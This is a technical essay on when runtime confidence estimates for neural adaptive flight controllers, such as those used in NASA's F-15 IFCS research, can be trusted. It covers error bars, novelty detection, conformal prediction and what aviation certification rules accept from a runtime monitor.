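A learning controller can do well in four ways that are easy to confuse: the network's output may have low variance, meaning that the data tightly constrain its weights; its error bars may be calibrated; its output may be correct; and the aircraft may fly safely with that output in its controls. None of these guarantees any of the others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast with the same chance of rain every day of the year. The forecast is calibrated if that chance matches the share of rainy days, but it does not help in planning a particular day. A network that gives a wrong answer with a tiny variance has the opposite fault, which is more dangerous in an aircraft.

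Five hard cases show how these properties come apart:

| Case | Low variance? | Calibrated? | Correct output? | Safe flight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor local solution | Yes | No | No | Uncertain |
| Unusual but safe manoeuvre | Often not | Possibly | Usually | Yes |
| Slow deterioration | Yes | Only if old data fade | If learning keeps up | For a time |
| Wrong training targets | Yes | Only against the targets | No | Uncertain |
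| Converged network, poorer handling | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | Not assured |

### A narrow band around a poor solution

Jacklin and colleagues attribute the Confidence Tool's failure to detect local solutions to networks having more adjustable parameters than the system has degrees of freedom, so many different weight settings can look optimal. If a continuous range of weights fits the data equally well, the error surface has a flat valley, and the error bar correctly widens for any input whose output depends on the undetermined weights. But if the solutions lie in separate valleys, the curvature at the bottom of one gives no information about the others, including whether they are deeper.

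A Bayesian estimate can give a narrow confidence band around a wrong weight. Consider a network with a single weight w and the output sin(wx), trained on 100 examples of sin(3x) spaced evenly between x = 0 and x = 2π, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.1. The correct weight is 3, but gradient descent from any starting weight between 1.4 and 2.2 stops at about 1.72. The typical error there is 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a network that always outputs zero. Because the error rises steeply on either side of 1.72, the Bayesian formula gives a 95% band of only about ±0.21. Re-estimating the noise from the errors would widen the band to about ±1.8.

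The validity index uses those errors, so it is more likely to expose the poor fit. If all 100 examples fell in one cell, the interval would also be about ±1.8 for an individual residual but only ±0.18 for the mean residual, so the choice between the two formulas matters a great deal. The novelty detector examines the data before the network learns from them, so its output would be the same whether the weight ended at 1.72 or at 3.

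When a Sigma-Pi network is trained on measured targets, its training error has only one minimum, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. The network can still give a poor answer with a narrow confidence band if its fixed functions cannot represent the damage. Networks with a hidden layer can get stuck in a poor local minimum, as can DCS networks, whose cells can settle in poor positions.

Jacklin and colleagues discuss looking for a global solution by extracting if-then rules from a trained network and its data, but they reject this method for networks that learn in operation. Engineers could instead train several copies from different starting weights. In the example, a copy that started at 2.8 would reach 3, and engineers would see the problem because the two copies disagreed. The copy with the smaller errors would then be the better one to use, but this approach requires running several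 networks at once.

### An unfamiliar manoeuvre on a healthy aircraft

A pilot may fly a steep turn that is missing from the nominal recording, and the novelty detector would flag it. The software separates transients from failures by how long they last, so it would classify a turn held for 20 seconds, far longer than a gust, as a failure.

The Bayesian band may also widen, since the turn brings new combinations of inputs. That would be a reasonable warning even though the aircraft is safe, because the network has little training data for them. The validity index could stay small if the software used the nearest cell's statistics without checking how far away that cell was. Once new targets arrived, the index would rise only if the network predicted them badly.

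The detector could avoid this false alarm by scoring sensor readings and derivative errors separately. In an unusual turn, the sensor readings are new, but the derivative errors should stay small if the pre-trained network is accurate in that condition. A jammed surface changes the derivative errors. SVDD loses this distinction because it combines all the inputs into one distance.

Novelty is still a useful warning, because error bars tend to become less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) examines networks that quickly approximate simulations of airflow around airfoils. On familiar data, typical errors were only 9% and 18% larger than two uncertainty estimates indicated. The researchers rescaled both estimates to fit those data, but both became overconfident at angles of attack outside the fitting range. The estimates still tended to be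 larger where the errors were larger, with a rank correlation of a little over 0.6, so they remained more useful for ranking predictions than for bounding their errors. The researchers also warn that calibration can appear to survive a change in conditions because the network was already inaccurate before it.

A monitor can avoid many false alarms by estimating danger instead of unfamiliarity. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes such a monitor for test pilots, who fly manoeuvres on aircraft with uncertain characteristics. It predicts the aircraft's state a short time ahead and classifies that state as safe or unsafe by comparing it with the nearest states from simulated flights. In tests on a flight dynamics model, the monitor reliably identified unsafe scenarios and outperformed simpler methods. An unfamiliar turn would raise no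 alarm if similar simulated states were safe. Damage outside the simulated range is harder to assess, because even the nearest simulated flight may be a poor guide.

### Deterioration that becomes the new normal

Gupta and colleagues want adaptive controllers to compensate for slow wear as well as sudden failures. Slow wear is a problem for any monitor that updates its baseline. For example, a derivative error might grow by 0.01 on every flight. A detector with a fixed limit of 0.05 would raise an alarm on the sixth flight. A detector that reset its limit after each flight to 0.05 beyond the latest data would never raise one. After 50 flights the error would be 0.5, ten times the original limit.

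Whether the error bar is accurate depends on how much history the calculation keeps. If it averages all 50 flights equally, the estimate is about 0.25 when the true value is 0.5, so a band of ±0.20 does not include the true value. A shorter memory lets the estimate follow the drift, so both the output and its narrow band can be correct. The validity index would also be small if its statistics came from recent data.

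When a network compensates well for wear, reassuring reports about the network can be true while the aircraft is still wearing out. The compensation hides the wear from the pilot until the remaining control surfaces run out of travel. The network's growing correction is good evidence of the wear, so engineers could track it from flight to flight. They could also keep a fixed boundary, set when the aircraft was new, alongside any boundary they update.

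Estimating damage severity directly also keeps a fixed reference. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) does this for drone blades, using a network trained on examples to estimate the probable severity. It gave a 92% probability of a fault for a blade with 10% damage, but only 64% for one with 5% damage. Its 90% intervals contained the true severity in 92% to 100% of cases, but the tests used data from the training set, with 40 short recordings per condition, so they do not show how well the intervals would work on another drone. On healthy blades the estimates were wrong by 2.8 percentage points on average, more than half the size of the smaller fault, so early wear would be hard to distinguish from none.

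### A good fit to wrong targets

If a faulty sensor or the parameter identification software supplies consistent but wrong targets, the network can fit them closely and the validity index stays small. The Bayesian band also becomes narrow because there are plenty of data, and re-estimating the noise keeps it narrow because the residuals are small. If every target is 0.3 too high with a scatter of 0.02, a band of ±0.04 can contain 95% of the targets but never the true value. The band would still pass a calibration test that used the recorded targets.

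The novelty detector would react to such a fault only until it accepted the data as persistent, and it would not react at all if the fault was already in the nominal recording.

Wrong input values can severely impair control even when the vehicle is undamaged. *Same World, Different Knowledge* (2026) tests learned models that predict a vehicle's motion from inputs including its mass and thrust calibration. With correct values, one model succeeded in 68 to 71 of 100 obstacle scenes. In a separate test without obstacles, it lost most of its success when the values were corrupted to be too high or too low.

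Detecting this kind of error requires information that does not contain the same error. An example is the landing system of Valentin and colleagues, whose network locates the four corners of a runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each location. On familiar images, these estimates were well calibrated except for a slight overconfidence, which widening them by about 20% would correct. The researchers warn that on unfamiliar images the network may be highly confident and badly wrong.

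They therefore added a check based on one that satellite navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. The four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation together take only six numbers to describe. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the corners, then measures the remaining mismatch. In one failure, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true location, and no aircraft position could fit all four corners. When the researchers imposed the same error on their validation images, the check clearly separated faulty cases from normal ones.

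The check fails if the errors are consistent with one another, because four wrong corners can then still fit a possible aircraft position. On an F-15, comparing the angle-of-attack sensor with a value calculated from airspeed and inertial measurements would reveal a stuck sensor, as long as the calculation didn't use the faulty reading.

### A converged network on an aircraft that handles worse

Gupta and colleagues measured how damage changed the F-15's handling in simulation. They matched its pitch response with a simple model, which in its usual form is

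q/δ = K (s + L) e^(−τs) / (s² + 2ζωs + ω²)

Here δ is the stick movement, q is the resulting pitch rate, and s is the variable control engineers use to represent rates of change. K sets the size of the response, and L depends on how strongly lift rises with angle of attack. The natural frequency ω indicates how quickly the aircraft responds, the damping ζ indicates how strongly it resists oscillation, and τ is the delay.

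| | Healthy aircraft | Damaged aircraft with trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Damping | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Natural frequency | 2.9 rad/s | 2.02 rad/s |
| Delay | 0.005 s | 0.026 s |

The damaged aircraft responds more slowly, has less damping and has about five times the delay, but these changes do not make it unsafe. Its damping and delay are both within US military guidelines for the best level of handling in demanding flight, which allow damping between 0.35 and 1.30 and a delay of up to 0.10 seconds. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the extra delay is not large.

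But the simple model matched the damaged aircraft less well than the healthy one, so its three numbers describe the damaged aircraft less accurately. The researchers attribute the mismatch to more complicated effects that the model omits, which a pilot might notice. They also don't give the three numbers for the damaged aircraft with the network switched off, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the damage and how much from the network.

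Their other tests show that an active network may do little for handling. It reduced pitch overshoot when the canard gain was negative but made essentially no difference at the largest positive gain. After the initial jolt, the response to the pilot's stick was the same with the network on or off.

In this case a narrow error band and a small validity index could both be accurate, because the network may have learned its task well. The novelty detector would keep flagging the data as unlike healthy flight whether the aircraft handled well or badly. Gupta and colleagues do not show the error band and the handling for the same damaged flight, because the band came from the Dryden simulator and the pitch measurements came from a Simulink model.

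To find out how an aircraft handles, a monitor has to examine its response to the pilot, for instance by fitting the pitch model in flight when the stick is moving enough. Measuring the network's prediction error more carefully would not show this. *Same World, Different Knowledge* measures errors both on a shared set of trajectories and on the trajectories each model produced itself, and the same input conditions ranked differently on the two measures.

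### What adaptive conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction sets the width of a band around a prediction from past errors, without assuming that they are Gaussian. If there are 99 past errors and the next one is equally likely to take any rank among all 100, it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest past error, which is used as the half-width of the band. The method requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A failure in flight breaks that condition because the errors after it have a different distribution from those before.

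Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the band after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the desired miss rate, αₜ is the rate the method currently uses to choose the width, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next band. For any sequence of data, the average miss rate over T predictions differs from α by at most

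(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

Adaptive conformal inference guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, so its bands can still miss at the moment of failure. With a 95% target and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, the miss rate over T frames can differ from 5% by up to 191/T. At 80 frames a second, ten seconds contain 800 frames, and the guarantee allows up to 231 misses, or nearly three seconds of wrong bands. The limit takes about four minutes to fall to one percentage point.

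The method can react much faster than that, but the reaction may not be useful. If αₜ is 0.05 when a surface jams, eleven misses in a row push it below zero in about 0.14 seconds, and the band becomes infinitely wide. If the method still takes its widths from the healthy aircraft's errors, nine frames with infinite bands bring αₜ back to zero, and the next finite band misses again. From then on, 19 frames with infinite bands follow each miss. Coverage over this cycle averages exactly 95%, but every band is either infinite or wrong until the software includes errors from the damaged aircraft.

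A larger step size speeds up the response but makes the bands fluctuate more. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this fluctuation is unavoidable. Over 10,000 frames, an ideal 95% band would miss about 500 times, and chance alone would typically shift that count by about 22. A method that forces the count closer to 500 has to widen or narrow its bands to offset this chance variation. They show that these extra adjustments become necessary when the permitted deviation from the target miss rate shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of frames, as it does for adaptive conformal inference with a fixed step.

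Stricter guarantees are possible but have drawbacks. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a limit on the miss rate that must hold after every prediction, so that good performance later cannot make up for early misses. With a 10% limit, the first nine predictions may contain no misses. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) reports methods that kept the running miss rate below the target in every simulation where conditions did not change. In the last phase, their bands were 3% to 6% wider than those of adaptive conformal inference. They also gave no band for 15% to 23% of the first phase, and a damaged aircraft may need the network's correction during such an early period.

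Tests with changing conditions show the same difficulty. In a simulation with one abrupt change, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction* (2026) finds that ordinary conformal bands recovered slowly and missed the true value too often. Adaptive bands restored coverage mainly by widening everywhere. The paper's own method, which gives more weight to similar inputs, restored coverage with much narrower bands. *Neural Barriers* (2026), which applies conformal bands to an adaptive safety controller, reports too little coverage at the start of its runs and better coverage later.

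*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up recovery by revising past residuals as the model changes. This would help with the validity index's outdated statistics, but the guarantee still concerns the long run. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds errors over shorter periods under additional smoothness assumptions. The basic method also treats a narrow miss and a catastrophic one the same, a weakness that *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) calls "severity-blindness".

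Of the five cases, conformal methods help most with the poor local solution, because large errors widen the band however steeply the loss rises around that solution. They also help with an unusual manoeuvre that the network predicts well, since unfamiliarity alone does not widen the band. They do not reveal slow deterioration, because the band adapts to it. Wrong targets also remain a problem, because the software uses them to count misses. If no target arrives, the software cannot count a miss, and *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) shows that such misses cannot be detected from the data.

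### Testing a newer method on an adaptive quadcopter

*Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) partly addresses the lack of targets that limited error-based monitoring of the second-generation F-15. For each half second of flight, the paper's software can compare the measured change in the vehicle's state with the change the model predicted. The error score is the largest discrepancy over any part of that period. Because each prediction covers the next half second, the software must wait that long to score it, and it keeps ten separate thresholds for the overlapping periods. The controller uses the resulting bound to decide how much room to leave around obstacles.

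In a test on a simulated quadcopter, the neural network adapted all its weights during a five-second flight in wind. The bound held 98.77% of the time, against a target of 90%. With adaptation off, the network predicted the wind's effects poorly, and the bound widened and held 94.0% of the time. The controller then did not fly the quadcopter through a narrow gap, which was sensible given the poor predictions. The bound from a comparison method that estimated the disturbance differently held only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle.

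These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the long-run guarantee because, at 20 decisions a second, each threshold received only about ten updates. Coverage well above 90% also suggests that the bound was cautious rather than calibrated.

Damage to an aircraft would make all three of the method's main assumptions less likely to hold. The first is that the sensors measure the vehicle's state correctly. A constant sensor offset cancels out when the software subtracts one reading from another, so it could go unnoticed. The second is that the disturbance changes no faster than a set limit. A jammed or broken control surface changes the forces almost at once, and allowing for changes 100 times as fast can make the bound ten times as wide. The third is that the controller can always find a safe command within the bound. A damaged aircraft may have no such command, even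 if the network's output and its error estimate are both correct.

Recordings from the F-15 would be a harder test than the quadcopter simulation. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes subjecting the adaptive controller to an abrupt change in the aircraft's stability. Replaying those flights would show how long each newer bound failed after the change and how wide it became before it recovered. A replay could not show how the aircraft would have flown if the bound had influenced its controls.

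## What aviation rules accept from a runtime monitor

The F-15 was a research aircraft, so NASA could decide for itself how far to trust a monitor. A manufacturer selling a learning controller would need approval from an authority such as the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). By 2008 the FAA had not certified any flight controller that learned in flight. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) listed what was missing for certification.

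### The gaps of 2008

Jacklin reviewed 25 kinds of evidence that DO-178B calls for and judged six harder to supply for an adaptive controller: the performance requirements, the software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the life-cycle data and the overall certification plan. A developer could write all six, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and the engineer it designates for the project make that judgement, and they had no earlier approval to compare with.

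Engineers also lacked agreed measures of stability. For a conventional controller, they calculate gain and phase margins, which show how much stronger or more delayed its response could become before the aircraft went unstable. These margins assume fixed settings, so they don't apply while a network is changing its weights. Engineers also had no reliable procedure for verifying that learning reaches a correct solution in an acceptable time.

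Jacklin saw only two ways to close the gap in proving reliability. Designers could give the adaptive controller a narrower job, which makes the test plan more specific, or field it with tools that assess it continuously. He offered the Confidence Tool as an example. Another came from NASA's X-38 crew return vehicle, where software added small movements to the elevator and rudder commands at chosen frequencies, measured the response and calculated the stability margins in flight. The results agreed well with simulation. This method seems more promising for certification than the Confidence Tool, because regulators already know what a stability margin is and how large it should be. But it would work only while the controller's settings were nearly steady.

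Ten years later, Nguyen (2018) returned to the list in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems*. NASA had defined metrics in 2009 for stability margin, transient performance, steady-state error and control limiting, but they still needed validation in simulation and flight, and there was no standard benchmark simulation. Nguyen wrote that the challenge with monitors is "to know what to monitor and how to make meaningful inference". The FAA had not yet certified any adaptive flight controller, and Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that it still had not.

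The gap in test methods has narrowed the most. RASCLE, a program at NASA's Langley centre, searched for instability by following the direction in which stability fell fastest. Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the aircraft model that made their controller perform worst. No certification plan has followed, and the main standard now in preparation does not cover learning in flight.

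### The credit a monitor can earn

For large aircraft, the binding US rule is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Regulations. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, which FAA guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour, and it must not result from a single failure. The rule does not single out neural networks. Applicants must show that they comply, and for software they usually do so through DO-178C, which RTCA issued in December 2011 to replace DO-178B. In 2006 slides, Jacklin raised the possibility that the new edition would address adaptive systems, but Nguyen points out that it does not.

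DO-178C added guidance for parameter data, meaning files of values that change how a program behaves without changing its code. The weights of a frozen network could plausibly count as such a file, but weights that change in flight could not, because developers have to verify the file's contents before use.

A system safety assessment considers what happens if a function stops working or gives a wrong output. The worst effect determines how rigorously engineers must develop the software, from level A for catastrophic effects down to level E for no safety effect. DO-178C lets a monitor reduce the level of the function it watches. If the monitor catches the wrong outputs, the worst outcome is that the function stops, so the function's software needs only the level appropriate to that loss.

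This credit has three conditions. The monitor must be developed to the assurance level set by the worst failure it guards against. It must detect the faults it is meant to detect under all necessary conditions. And a failure that causes the dangerous output must not also disable the monitor.

On a healthy F-15, for example, a wrong correction from the network could destroy the aircraft, so the network's software would need level A. Losing the network would do little harm because the conventional controller flies the healthy aircraft well. A level A monitor that could switch the network off would therefore allow a lower level for the network's software. Under ARP4754, SAE's companion guide for aircraft systems, if two independent parts would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, one can be level A, but the other must still be at least level C.

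The argument does not hold for a damaged aircraft that can't fly without the network. Losing the function is as bad there as a wrong output, so a monitor that can only switch the network off justifies no reduction. A manufacturer could avoid this problem by certifying the aircraft on its conventional controls and claiming no safety benefit from the network. Jacklin similarly suggests that adaptive software might qualify as a pilot aid in a lower safety category if the pilot had to activate it. His precedent is the wings-level button on a Garmin autopilot in Cirrus aircraft, which can recover from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch and is certified as part of the autopilot. But that autopilot does not learn, and a pilot whose aircraft has just lost part of a wing may not have time to activate the software.

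### Runtime assurance under ASTM F3269

ASTM International published its F3269 standard for drones in 2017 and widened it to aircraft systems generally in 2021. The standard describes runtime assurance, which lets an aircraft use a function that engineers cannot verify by ordinary means. While this untrusted function computes commands, a separate safety monitor checks whether the aircraft is staying within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to leave those limits, a switch cuts off the untrusted function and connects a trusted fallback, such as a simple controller that levels the wings. The monitor, switch and fallback need assurance that matches the hazard.

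The monitor has to act while the fallback can still recover the aircraft. The F-15's envelope monitor reacted too slowly in the simulated runaway. Designers therefore have to base the monitor's limit on what the fallback can recover from, which they can calculate for an undamaged aircraft. After damage, they no longer know how much control the fallback has, so a monitor with the same limit may trip too late.

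F3269 is an industry standard, and following it does not in itself satisfy a regulation. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that in November 2026 the FAA accepted a different ASTM standard, F3264-25, as a means of complying with 65 sections of its rules for smaller aeroplanes. Using F3264-25 is voluntary, and manufacturers can propose other methods. A manufacturer relying on F3269 would likewise need the FAA to accept it, either generally or for the aircraft in question.

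### Whether a confidence estimate fits the role

Of DO-178C's three conditions, the development level is probably the easiest for a confidence estimate to meet. The validity index and the novelty detector are ordinary programs that a team could write and test to level A. The condition becomes harder to meet if the detector adjusts its boundary in flight to suit a damaged aircraft, because the monitor is then also an online learner and raises the certification problem it was supposed to solve.

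Independence is harder. Each estimate relies on some of the same data as the network, so one stuck sensor could corrupt both. Running a second learning controller as a check would not necessarily help. DO-178B favours redundant systems that reach the same answer by different methods, but Jacklin warns that two adaptive controllers may reach the same end state by different routes and not be comparable until then.

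Fault coverage is the most serious obstacle. Safety assessments do not normally give software a failure rate, and they address programming errors through the development level. But a statistical monitor makes some mistakes even when its code is perfect, so the assessment has to include its miss rate. Suppose a network produces a dangerous correction once in 10,000 flight hours and the assessment allows one undetected case in a billion hours. The monitor may miss no more than one in 100,000 dangerous corrections. A monitor that catches 95% would miss 5,000 times as many as allowed. Showing the required rate by testing, at 95% confidence, would take about 300,000 dangerous corrections without a miss.

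Aviation accepts statistical monitors when there is good evidence for their error rates. A certified satellite navigation receiver compares redundant signals and raises an alert when its position may be wrong. The usual calculation assumes that satellite faults occur about once in 10,000 hours and allows the receiver to miss one in a thousand of them, which gives one undetected fault in ten million hours. Those figures are based on long experience with the same satellites and a fixed model of their errors. A network adapting to new damage has no comparable record, even counting NASA's few simulated failures.

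The estimates would fit more easily as an extra input to a simpler monitor. On the F-15, for example, a wide error bar could have narrowed the window of the floating limiter, which restricted the network's authority. If the software could only tighten the limit, a missed warning would leave the original protection in place, and a false one would somewhat reduce performance on a healthy aircraft. Only the limiter would receive safety credit, so the confidence estimate could undergo less rigorous assurance. A false warning would be more of a concern on a damaged aircraft, because it would reduce the network's authority just when the pilot needed it.

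### What the AI documents cover

EASA has gone furthest in writing guidance on machine learning, although none of it is yet a general binding rule. Issue 2 of its concept paper, from March 2024, covers Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person, and Level 2 applications, in which it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. EASA asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they guarantee the model's performance. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside that domain, in both range and distribution, and indicate how uncertain its output is.

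Novelty detection and error bars would both fit those objectives. But Issue 2 assumes that developers freeze the model before approval, and for a frozen model, leaving the domain is a clear warning. A network that adapts to damage is meant to work outside the domain of normal flight, and its designers can't define the new domain in advance.

In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 3, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation). In reinforcement learning, software improves its decisions by trial and error, using a score as feedback. Including it does not necessarily allow learning in flight, because developers can train such a system entirely in a simulator and then freeze it.

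Formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a general framework for Levels 1 and 2 that covers supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning will come later. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

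Manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can write special conditions, which are requirements for one product whose features the existing rules do not cover. It has already used its concept papers in this way. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI traffic detector that might have gained certification early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. A learning flight controller could in principle get special conditions too, but it would be a far harder case, because the pilot still decides what to do after a mistaken traffic alert, whereas the F-15's network sent its corrections to the control surfaces.

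The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as an online-learning network does. The roadmap sets out principles for the FAA's future work, such as using industry standards and moving in small steps, but gives no procedure for getting a learning controller approved.

The industry standard furthest along is ARP6983 / ED-324, a joint document of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation of the seventh draft. The first issue covers only supervised learning completed before use, and only up to level C. The presentation lists "preventing online learning" among the ways the document limits risk. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified,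 or incorrect and not qualified. A runtime estimate of how far to trust a network at each moment has no obvious place in that scheme, and the presentation does not describe how the draft handles monitoring of the operating domain.

The first ballot on the draft drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December. A separate report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning has a target of mid-2027.

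| Document | Standing in late 2026 | Networks that learn in flight |
|---|---|---|
| US section 25.1309 | Binding rule for large aircraft | Same safety requirement as any other system |
| DO-178C | Accepted means of compliance | No specific guidance |
| ASTM F3269 | Published industry standard; use needs the authority's agreement | Could surround one with a monitor and fallback |
| EASA's first AI rule proposal | Awaiting responses to comments | Supervised and unsupervised learning only; reinforcement learning later |
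| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Excluded from the first issue |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published guidance | Excluded |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 3 | Proposed guidance | Adds reinforcement learning, which may be frozen before use |
| FAA roadmap | Statement of strategy | Separates them from fixed AI, without an approval procedure |

### Learning in flight on a Citation II

While the committees were deferring online learning, Konatala and colleagues flew an online-learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that Delft University of Technology operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They say these were the first flights of an online reinforcement learning control system on an aircraft certified under Europe's rules for large aeroplanes.

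Their controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft. For about 20 seconds it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and fitted a simple local model to the response. It then adjusted its control rule to reduce a combined measure of tracking error and control effort. In the earliest successful trial, the software stopped learning before the final test. From August 2023 it also learned continuously while flying.

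| Campaign | Trials | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Inverted model parameters twice; oscillation in roll; departure from level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Model-learning phase too short |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved out to 40 degrees and back during learning |

In one of the November failures, the inverted model led to inverted commands. A monitor could catch that by checking the sign of the estimated elevator effect, but designers would have to supply the correct sign, which is knowledge about the aircraft that this controller was deliberately designed to work without. Another monitor could measure how well the model predicts the aircraft's motion. The flights give little support for using that measure alone. Two consecutive trials had high prediction error, but one tracked its command decently and passed, while the other oscillated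 and failed.

The December failures are the closest thing in these flights to sudden damage. The controller handled a 40-degree flap setting, with slight oscillation, when the crew set the flaps before switching it on. It also handled smaller flap changes during learning, but it failed both times the flaps moved to 40 degrees and back while it was learning.

The safeguards lay mostly in the aircraft and the crew. The Citation kept its ordinary cable controls. An experimental fly-by-wire system, certified under the European rules, moved the control surfaces through servo motors. Engineers watched live data on one computer and adjusted settings on another. Before the flights, the team checked the controller in simulation and against the worst-case aircraft models, but had to skip a planned test with the flight hardware connected to a simulated aircraft. Konatala and colleagues describe no automatic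 limits or confidence estimate that could disconnect the controller.

They don't state the approval basis for the controller either. Its software ran under Ubuntu Linux on a desktop Intel processor, which suggests approval for research flying rather than certification to the DO-178C standard. European authorities usually allow test flights of uncertified equipment through a permit to fly, which sets conditions on who may fly the aircraft, where and how. Such a permit can rely on test pilots, good weather and spare altitude, none of which a manufacturer could promise for an airliner with a jammed stabilator. The team also did not test four of its 15 design requirements, including rejecting turbulence and tolerating an engine failure.

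## Whether runtime estimates can replace design-time evidence

Aviation rules let a monitor reduce the assurance that another function needs, on conditions that no confidence estimate has yet met. A bolder proposal would rely on the estimate in flight instead of most of the evidence about the network gathered before it. The strongest argument for this has five premises:

1. Tests before flight cannot cover a network that will change in flight.
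2. The runtime estimate tracks whether the network's current output is good enough.
3. It warns early enough for someone or something to act.
4. A safe action is available when it warns.
5. Engineers can verify the monitor by ordinary means, because the monitor does not learn.

Therefore, evidence about the monitor can stand in for evidence about the network.

If a monitor catches every dangerous output in time and a safe fallback always takes over, a bad network is useless but harmless. But the premises about tracking, timing and safe action are predictions about future flights, and engineers have to support them before takeoff. Even if the argument succeeds, it only moves the need for design-time evidence from the network to the monitor and the fallback controller.

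### What tests before flight can still find

Nobody can test the weights that a network will have after a future accident. Stability proofs have a similar limit. Jacklin points out that a stability proof applies only to the aircraft model it assumes, so if damage changes the aircraft, the proof no longer establishes anything about its stability.

Jacklin also doubts that simulation can cover enough cases. Eleven controller settings with five values each have 5¹¹, or nearly 49 million, combinations, but engineers do not always need to run them all. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) varied eleven settings of an IFCS research controller from 2001. They divided each setting's range into five parts and chose 487 runs that together covered every combination of these parts for any three settings.

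Slightly over half of the runs failed because an output became "not a number", the value a computer gives for an undefined calculation such as infinity divided by infinity. When the researchers repeated the runs without the neural networks, none failed in this way. They then used a model checker, a program that explores the possible executions of code. It ran out of memory on the whole simulation, but on the roll network alone it traced the fault to an exponential function whose input had no limit, and adding a limit removed the fault.

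A runtime estimate would have been a poor substitute for this work. Under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, "not a number" is never greater than a threshold. If the same fault made the width of an error bar "not a number", a monitor meant to sound an alarm when the width exceeded a threshold would not sound it. One extra line of code would prevent this, but only if someone found the problem before flight.

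Engineers can also use tests to predict what would happen at settings they did not test. He, Lee and Davies, in *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, ran an early IFCS simulator 967 times with different gains and learning rates. They fitted a statistical model to 867 of the runs and used it to predict, from the settings alone, whether the controller would remain stable in the other 100. The model missed three of 62 failures and wrongly predicted failure in eight of 38 successful runs. With only 62 failures to test on, the true miss rate could be as high as about 12%, so this is not strong evidence of safety. It does show that engineers can make useful predictions about untested settings and estimate the uncertainty of those predictions.

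The first premise is therefore true of the weights the network will learn, but not of the code or the learning rule, which stay the same. Jacklin suggests testing learning rules on artificial aircraft models that have one known solution, to see whether learning finds it. This test is still needed when there is a monitor, because a network that often fails to learn would keep triggering the alarm and do little to help a damaged aircraft.

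### Whether the estimate tracks a good output

Jacklin and colleagues nearly state the second premise when they write that a small variance indicates a probably reliable output, so good performance can be expected. But a network's output can be wrong even when its estimated confidence is high, as the poor local solution and the faulty training targets showed. A monitor could still be useful if such cases were rare enough, so the question is how rare they are and how anyone could demonstrate it.

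To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous outputs, engineers need about 3,000 independent failure trials without a miss. A monitor that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of catching n independent dangerous outputs in a row, and this chance falls to 5% when n reaches 2,995. If the monitor misses one during the trials, engineers need about 4,700 trials in total. The NASA and West Virginia papers of 2004 and 2005 contain five failure runs.

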